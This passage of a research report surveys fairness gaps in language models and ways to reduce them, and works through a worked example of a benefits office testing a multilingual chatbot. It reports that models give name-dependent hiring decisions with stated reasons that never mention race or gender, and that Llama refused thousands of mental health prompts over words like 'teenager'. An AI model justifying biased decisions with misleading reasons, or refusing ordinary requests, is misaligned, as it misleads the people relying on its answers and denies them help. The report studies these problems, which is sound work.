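The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with real chest pain might pay closer attention or panic. The three models are also obsolete. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on their own, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Better questions from the model and one clear recommendation could reduce both losses. More medical knowledge alone would help little, because these models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case. But even without users, the models had plenty of room to improve at choosing the right level of care, and the 2026 ChatGPT Health results show that better medical knowledge has not solved that problem.

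Even doctors seem to have difficulty using a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

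## Ways to reduce the gaps

Developers can change how they train a model, and the people who use it can change the request, the instructions or what they do with the answer. A remedy for one kind of gap may do nothing for another. For example, training a model on more Yoruba text won't stop it from rating a résumé differently because of the name on it.

### Changing the training

When models handle a language badly, the obvious remedy is to train them on more and better text in that language. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect, such as the strong results for Maltese. A direct test would train the same model with and without the extra text. The main difficulty is that people would first have to write or translate much of this text.

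Developers reduce stereotyping mostly through post-training. This made harmful gender stereotypes several times rarer in OpenAI's models, but Gao and colleagues suggest it also overcorrected some hiring decisions. Narrower methods correct one bias at a time. *Acmite* (2026) groups biased expressions into stereotype concepts and corrects the model only on inputs related to one of them. It reduced gender bias on six benchmarks in three model families, and the models' general ability remained competitive. The tests covered only gender bias, with two gender categories.

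*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse, so testing only one trait is risky. One of the methods it examines, BiasEdit, adjusts a small part of a model until a stereotyped sentence ending and its opposite are equally likely. Earlier work showed that BiasEdit barely harmed general performance, but did not check whether correcting one kind of stereotype affected the others.

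### Translating or rewriting the request

When a model handles a language poorly, a common workaround is to translate the request into English first, but this can now make answers worse. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in every original language tested than in English translation. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) likewise found that answering directly worked better in languages the model was well trained on, while translation into English still helped in languages with little training text. *Beyond English* (2025) got better results than either approach by translating only selected parts of the prompt. Models have since improved at low-resource languages, so full translation probably helps with fewer languages today.

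Rewriting a dialect into standard English has had limited success. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to rewrite 647 medical queries from African American English, then ran both versions through six search programs. Three programs found the right document more easily after the rewrite, and three did not change. The rewrite did not close the gap in any program that had a significant one between the dialects. The rewriting model can also add or drop a medical detail, which could do more harm than the original gap.

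A spelling checker would fix only part of the problem for people writing in non-native English. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's replies tend to mirror weak vocabulary and organisation in the request.

### Removing names

Many employers remove names before anyone reads a résumé. This prevents a model from reacting to the name, but other details can still reveal the applicant's background. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. When asked, models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly.

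Tan and colleagues concluded that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. However, they always removed languages last, so they never tested the other details without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) did so in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 Australian résumés that listed only English as a language. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 100% when the cues were explicit but ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the cues were faint.

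Whether this affects decisions is less clear. In Tan and colleagues' test, 18 models scored every résumé, and Chinese men most often ranked first. On average, the share of jobs in which a group's résumés got the top score was about 6 percentage points higher for the best group than for the worst. Chen and Xiao found almost no effect and ruled out a common difference of more than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale between minority and Anglo applicants.

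The measures may explain much of this disagreement. When a study counts top scores, a one-point difference can mean a lost place on a shortlist, but it barely changes an average. The languages themselves may also matter. When Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested.

An employer could also delete hobbies and volunteering, but a robotics club may be relevant when assessing an engineer. Deleting whole sections would also leave the wording of the other sections unchanged, and Keita and colleagues found that gendered descriptions alone changed salary estimates.

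AI-written résumés can carry such differences even though the applicant did not choose the words. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from the same 30 profiles under 40 different names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still reliably tell the men's résumés from the women's, because the models had chosen slightly different gender-neutral words for each. Whether a name was Turkish or German left much weaker traces.

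### Telling the model not to discriminate

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that such instructions greatly reduced bias in short, invented scenarios. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the improvement held up in more realistic hiring scenarios.

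Researchers gave models real IT résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each applicant. They tried four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement about equal treatment. One explicitly banned both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. With a short prompt, all four open-weight models had racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less.

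Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a real company, job locations and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps favoured Black applicants, and similar but generally smaller ones favoured women. The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the passages in which Meta praised diversity.

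Asking the commercial models to give reasons before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of applicants. No bias was visible in the reasons. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams", citing in part transferable skills from government IT work, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing in part a lack of experience at a modern technology company.

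The extra context may have exposed an existing preference as well as creating a new one. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. In the realistic test, Mistral accepted 40%. Either way, an employer who had tried the instruction only on simple prompts would have trusted it too much.

Results from other tasks are mixed, and the wording of the instruction matters. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models wrote stories from 3,555 prompts. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference, while telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced harmful associations. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of economic advice for Indian users, found that a fairness instruction reduced bias in many models but increased it in others.

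Instructions can also move a bias to a less visible place. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had four models assess real mortgage applications with altered neighbourhood details and give standard reason codes. With no fairness instruction, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations of model, state and group. With a mild instruction based on US lending law, the number rose to 35. Unlike a specific reason such as credit history, "Other" doesn't tell applicants what they could improve.

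### Editing the model's internal states

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer of its network. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to race or gender and neutralise it while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race and averaged the activations for each group.
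2. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled each number by how much it normally varies, and shrank the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. They moved every new activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. If the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers repeated this for gender and applied both edits at every layer.

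The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. The researchers had found the direction using other scenarios, but the edit also worked where removing a name would not have helped, because the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It also changed how strict some models were. In the realistic test, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this one seems too large for that explanation. Even with a 12-point racial gap, the favoured group's acceptance rate before the edit would have been only about 60%,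 which is below the overall rate afterwards. An employer would have to check again how strict the model is after editing it.

Other studies have had less success. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used a race representation from university admissions decisions to correct hiring decisions. This reduced a Gemma model's bias score by 63%, but a similar transfer did little for Llama 3.2. The models had only 2 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent race more consistently across tasks.

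Editing a model's internals does not always reduce bias more than a prompt does. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found that switching off internal features linked to race had no effect in three of five medical tasks, while instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced bias in four of the five. However, the study's method for finding these features may have missed where the models actually used race.

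An edit can also change a model's output while leaving the trait detectable in its internal activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Three common methods changed which gender the model's next word was likely to suggest, but a new classifier could then identify the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, up from 78% before the edit. Pushing men's and women's activations in opposite directions presumably adds a new difference between them. A stronger method cut the figure to 63%, but it also lowered accuracy in identifying the person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%. A gentler version avoided most of that loss when the model wrote longer text.

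Some edits are more selective. In the clearest case in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a gender direction from a Mistral model reduced gender-specific recommendations but barely changed race-specific ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found no measurable loss on general knowledge or school maths after an edit to reduce dialect bias, though its samples were too small to detect a loss of a point or two. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond exam scores at 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. It found that side effects were common but largely predictable before an edit.

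All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet has to rely on the developer to make the edit.

### Repeating, shuffling and allowing ties

Averaging several answers reduces random variation but not consistent bias. Averaging four independent runs would halve the typical run-to-run variation in GPT-5.2's financial advice, at four times the cost, but would not remove the effect of a gender label.

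Shuffling the applicants and comparing each pair in both orders both counter position bias. Shuffling takes almost no extra effort, while comparing in both orders doubles the number of requests but makes the results depend less on chance.

Letting the model declare a tie can make a larger difference. Chen and Xiao had models compare résumés with and without a section on community activities and interests. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. The results implied a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, which would look like severe discrimination. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

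Ties were the right answer here because the applicants were equally qualified. But Castleman and colleagues found that some models also decline to choose when one applicant is clearly better, so an employer should test both cases. Someone must also decide how to break ties. A lottery would be fair between equally qualified applicants, while passing the pair to a recruiter could bring back human bias.

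### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Most companies that use AI in hiring keep a person involved. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test whether reviewers correct a biased system, they had 528 people complete 1,526 hiring scenarios. Each scenario had two White men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, plus one unqualified applicant. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick more people from one group than the other.

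The researchers controlled the AI recommendations. They based the moderate bias on tests of real models, and under severe bias the AI recommended only one group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
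| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People followed a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted a severe one only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor followed them in some cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% against the usual stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

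The participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the four main applicants were about equally good and it never recommended the unqualified applicant. They were also online volunteers rather than recruiters, and each saw only one example of each level of bias. A real recruiter might resist more when the AI recommends someone clearly worse. But bias between equally good applicants is hard to see in a single shortlist, so a reviewer who checks one vacancy at a time is likely to miss it. Having reviewers choose before they see the recommendation may work better, since participants who saw no recommendation treated the groups about equally.

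### Why no remedy meets every criterion

Even a system that ignores names and group labels can fail some definitions of fairness. Suppose it screens 1,000 people from each of two groups. The base rate, or share of people who are qualified, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
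| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (share of the qualified who are selected) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who are selected) | 20% | 5% |

The system is equally precise and equally sensitive for both groups, yet an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. For a base rate p,

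false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity.

With precision and sensitivity both at 0.8, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Raising group B's rate to 20% at the same sensitivity would mean selecting 160 of its 800 unqualified people, which would lower the group's precision to 50%.

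Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, ratings that were equally precise for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

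Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. A group's average score must then equal its base rate. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x,

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and so p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

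If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its rate of positive cases. Fairness in errors would also require positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for negative cases. If the groups have different rates of positive cases, all these conditions can hold only when the scores are always right, with every positive case scored 1 and every negative case scored 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does not avoid the problem.

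People therefore have to choose a criterion that suits the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. These choices are debatable, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The base rates may also be wrong. Data on reoffending usually count arrests, which depend on both where the police look and who commits crimes.

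Better predictions make the conflict smaller. If precision and sensitivity both rose to 0.95, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 15 points to less than 4.

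## Testing whether a model can be trusted for a task and a population

An organisation that wants to use a language model has to find out how well it works for its own task and users. Suppose a benefits office in an American city wants a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility, deadlines and documents in English, Spanish and Tigrinya. Good scores on exams and general bias tests are a reason to try a model, but they don't show whether a Tigrinya speaker who asks about rent support will get the right answer.

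### Deciding which errors matter

The office should begin by writing down what the model will do, who will use it and what each kind of error would cost. If the chatbot tells an eligible person that they don't qualify, that person could lose months of payments. If it tells an ineligible person to apply, that person wastes perhaps an hour. Suppose the office values the first error at $1,000 and the second at $50, and compares two models on 100 questions.

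| | Correct | Wrong refusals | False hopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 4 | 4 | $4,200 |
| Model B | 87 | 1 | 12 | $1,600 |

Model B is less accurate but does far less harm. The dollar values are guesses, but Model A would be better only if a false hope cost more than three-eighths as much as a wrong refusal.

The test questions should come from the office's own records, with answers that experienced staff have agreed on. Translators can put the questions into all three languages so that the office can compare the results directly. But translated questions are tidier than what people type, so the office also needs messages that Spanish and Tigrinya speakers wrote themselves. In the American test of voting information, most of the extra faults in Spanish were missing details, so a missing deadline should count as an error here too. People who read Tigrinya well must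 mark the Tigrinya answers, because an LLM judge that is weak in the language may miss the chatbot's mistakes.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 90% in English and 85% in Spanish. A small test could easily miss the difference. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If each group gets different questions, the number of questions per group is about

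n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes only about 200 questions per group, while a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800.

Asking the same questions in both languages is more efficient, because hard questions then count equally against both. If d is the share of questions that the model gets right in only one of the two languages, the number of questions is about

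n = 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)².

On the Iranian engineering exams, GPT-5 answered 14% of questions correctly in one language but not the other. At that rate, detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy between the two languages would take about 440 questions, each asked in both.

The worst-group score can mislead when samples are small. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for each of ten groups, and a tester asks 100 questions per group. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 85% by chance alone. A tester who finds such a score should collect new questions for that group before concluding that the model serves it badly.

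For rare but serious errors, even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an office that answers 20,000 questions a year could give 200 people a harmful answer. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the questions people will ask. Asking thirty questions ten times each would not be enough, because a current model may get the same question wrong every time.

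### Variants, several measures and new versions

The office should still ask each question more than once and in more than one wording, and report the share of questions for which every answer is right (pass^k). It should also run paired tests in which only the person's name or background differs.

Testers should use several measures, because a problem may show up in one and not in others. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that does this for software that ranks job applicants. Language models wrote 100 neutral résumés and made nine versions of each, with signals of traits such as gender, age or disability. Some applicants suited the job and others did not, so the audit could also detect unqualified people moving up the list. The researchers calculated nine measures for the neutral résumés and for each set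 of changed ones, giving 90 results.

With so many results, some would look significant by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Applicants' scores and places on the shortlist stayed within the audit's limits. Measures of rank movement and ranking quality gave borderline results, including one for the neutral résumés. The added traits cannot have caused that result, so a borderline warning may just mean that the ranking is unstable or poor. The example used invented résumés for only five jobs. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

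An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap in OpenAI's models reversed between 2023 and 2024, so a correction based on the 2023 result would have pushed the newer model in the wrong direction. The benefits office should repeat its test whenever the developer updates the model, the office edits its instructions, or the benefit rules change. It should add new questions each time, because a team that keeps adjusting a chatbot to pass the same test will eventually fit it to those questions.

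### Weighting unfairness by harm

An organisation with several uses for a model may want one fairness score that gives more weight to serious harms. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, proposed such a score and calculated it for eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chat have a weight of 1. If s is a model's fairness on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is the dataset's weight,

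HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw.

Six of the 12 datasets are in the most serious category, so they account for two-thirds (18/27) of the weight in the score. The table shows each model's weighted score, the plain average of its 12 results, and its lowest result, all on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | HALF score | Plain average | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 28 (court cases) |
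| o4-mini | 58.5 | 55.5 | 21 (court cases) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 56.6 | 37 (open-ended chat) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 8 (medical questions with misleading cues) |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 10 (mental health posts) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 45.8 | 16 (film recommendations) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.3 | 42.5 | 13 (recruitment) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 42.7 | 12 (mental health messages) |

No model was fair everywhere, and the differences within a model were larger than those between models. Llama 3.2 3B scored 87 in education and 16 in film recommendations. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 64 in the most serious category, where the other three commercial models averaged 54, but only 25 in education, where they averaged 50. An office that chose a model by its overall score could therefore pick one that is weak at the office's own task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the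 pattern is more useful now than the scores.

Mekky and colleagues also report that weighting by harm changes the ranking substantially, but this seems to come from a mistake. Their "unweighted" column matches each model's score on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, rather than the average of its 12 results. With the correct averages, weighting only swaps o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the 1B Llama with the 8B one, and the gap within each pair is small with or without weighting.

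A model can also score well on fairness while doing the task poorly. On court cases, the Llama models' results varied by only 1.3 to 1.7 points with the person's characteristics, compared with 5 to 7 points for the commercial models. But the Llama models scored only 12% to 25% on the task, while the commercial models scored 46% to 60%. A model that does badly for everyone has little room to do worse for one group, so testers should report accuracy alongside fairness, as with hiring software.

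Refusals can distort the score in the other direction. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in one mental health test, often when the text contained words such as "minor" or "teenager". Mekky and colleagues count this as low fairness even though the model gave no biased answer. That seems right from a teenager's point of view, but the remedy would be to change when the model refuses rather than correct a stereotype.

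The weights are value judgments, and Mekky and colleagues invite users to change them. They say medical translation belongs in the most serious category, and the benefits office could reasonably say the same about translating a letter that stops someone's payments.

### Profiles of what a model can do

Capability profiles can help an organisation decide which models and tasks to test first. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose comparing a model with people on each task. If x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores, then

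z = (x − μ) / σ.

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, where a z-score is the number of human standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average. They suggest capping z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score was −1.02. Its index for these two tasks is 1.50. The index for the newer Gemini 3 Pro is 0.91, mainly because that model improved so much on the puzzles.

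An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly poor model would also score 0. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the competition figures as an expert average, and the model would look much further ahead if it were compared with ordinary adults. They offer the two-task example only as an illustration. For the benefits office, the separate z-scores would be more useful than the index if some of the tasks resembled its own.

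Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to match models to jobs directly. They compare a model to a high jumper. Knowing that someone can clear two metres predicts their next jump better than knowing that they cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. The method, published in August 2026, has three steps:

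1. Language models rate how much of each mental ability, such as planning or memory, a test question demands. A statistical model then estimates an AI system's level on eight combined abilities from the questions it gets right and wrong.
2. Employees choose the five most important activities in their job and divide 100 points among the abilities that each one needs.
3. The method averages the system's ability levels, c, using the employees' points as weights, w. The result is log S = Σ(w × c), where S is the system's suitability.

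Suppose answering a customer needs 60% language and 40% planning. Across the six systems in the study, the average levels were 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning, so log S would be 0.6 × 4.02 + 0.4 × 1.99 ≈ 3.2. In this formula, strong language partly makes up for weak planning. That may overrate systems for a task where one bad plan ruins the result, and the method lets users choose a stricter formula.

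Prunty and colleagues used 19,535 test questions and answers from 410 employees. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 work activities, and the order of the other systems changed little from one activity to the next. The employees considered much the same abilities important for every activity, so the method mostly ranked the systems by overall strength. It was more informative about which tasks to try first, such as research, administration and data analysis, which combined high importance with good suitability. In one company, an experienced customer service employee also rated duties such as telling customers about their rights, which is close to what the benefits office wants.

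The scores can be used to compare systems and tasks, but they do not give the chance of success, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. Language is also scored as a single ability, so a high score would not show that a system can explain a rule in Tigrinya.

### Whether users can tell when an answer is wrong

Morris and colleagues argue that people who see a model do something very difficult may overestimate how well it does everything else. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the experiment on consultants and the British medical trial, in which people picked out a model's correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But people have less reason to check a model that is usually right, so they may miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

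Prunty and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users in which reliability was the top concern, but users can worry about mistakes without knowing which answers contain them. Morris and colleagues suggest showing users a profile of the model's abilities or having the model warn them when a task is outside its strengths, though they accept that this information could confuse people. A short warning about a particular answer would probably help more than a chart of the model's abilities.

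In a pilot, the benefits office could ask people after each answer whether they would act on it, then calculate the share of wrong answers they accepted in each language. Someone who reads the official rules in English can check an answer more easily than someone who depends on the chatbot to translate them, so the same error rate could do more harm in Tigrinya than in English.

### Stated confidence in different languages

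A model can also say how confident it is, and the office could send uncertain answers to staff. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that it matches the model's accuracy. To measure calibration, testers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers.

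Good calibration overall can hide a model's overconfidence on a small group. Suppose the chatbot answers directly whenever it is at least 90% confident, and its average confidence on those answers is 94%.

| | Answers given directly | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8,100 | 95% |
| Tigrinya | 800 | 80% |
| Both | 8,900 | 93.7% |

The combined accuracy almost exactly matches the stated confidence, but one in five direct answers in Tigrinya is wrong, and under the office's rule none of them go to staff. The same could happen to people who write in a dialect or leave out details, so testers should measure calibration separately for each group.

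The office could set a higher threshold for Tigrinya, but this helps only if the model's correct Tigrinya answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that gives every Tigrinya answer 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement between repeated answers is not a safe substitute, since a model may repeat the same mistake every time.

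### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

A common check in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring method as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The rule can miss gaps that paired tests find. In the 2004 experiment with human employers, the callback rate for Black-sounding names was 0.67 times the rate for White-sounding names, which fails the rule. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of almost the same size in percentage points, but in favor of Black-sounding names. It passes the rule because it accepted over 40% of both groups, which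 made the ratio about 0.93.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires a compliance assessment and ongoing monitoring. These requirements take effect in stages, so a company has to check which already apply to it.

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a lighter law to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must still tell people about the use of such tools. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct wrong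 personal data and, in some cases, ask for human review. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The most important American court case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system and being rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination. She let the case continue under the theory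 of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed people to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for that step a low bar. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action that also covers race, sex and disability.

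Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group. It says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). That similarity is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail. In 2024, Workday's system handled about 13 applications for every job offer, so a fair test would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants. The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

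In the Workday dispute, the two sides cannot agree on who received a score, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. An organisation could answer such questions if it recorded which version of a tool assessed each person and kept group information separately for audits.

### The benefits office decides

The benefits office now tests its chatbot on 450 past questions from people who turned out to be eligible, asking each question in all three languages. The office decides in advance that the chatbot may answer alone in a language only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of eligible people. The results are invented.

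| | English | Spanish | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete answers | 94% | 88% | 71% |
| Wrong refusals | 2 (0.4%) | 7 (1.6%) | 27 (6.0%) |
| Upper limit for the true rate of wrong refusals | 1.4% | 2.9% | 8.2% |

The chatbot passes in English but not in Spanish. Its observed rate in Spanish is below 2%, but 450 questions are too few to rule out a higher true rate. If the true rate is 1.6%, showing that it is below 2% would take more than 2,000 questions. It would be cheaper to have staff check every Spanish answer that tells someone they don't qualify. Staff should make their own decision before seeing the chatbot's answer, so that it doesn't sway them. That check would not catch missing details, so each Spanish answer should also include the official list of deadlines and documents.

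The chatbot is not good enough to answer alone in Tigrinya, so staff should keep working with interpreters. English speakers would then get instant answers while Tigrinya speakers wait. Withholding the chatbot from everyone would remove that difference without helping Tigrinya speakers. The office could instead use the staff time it saves on English questions for the Tigrinya service, and check that waiting times there fall.

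Before a full launch, the office should run a small pilot with real applicants, who may leave out facts that the written questions include. It should also test the next version of the model in Tigrinya soon after release, because translation has recently improved fastest in the languages that models handle worst.
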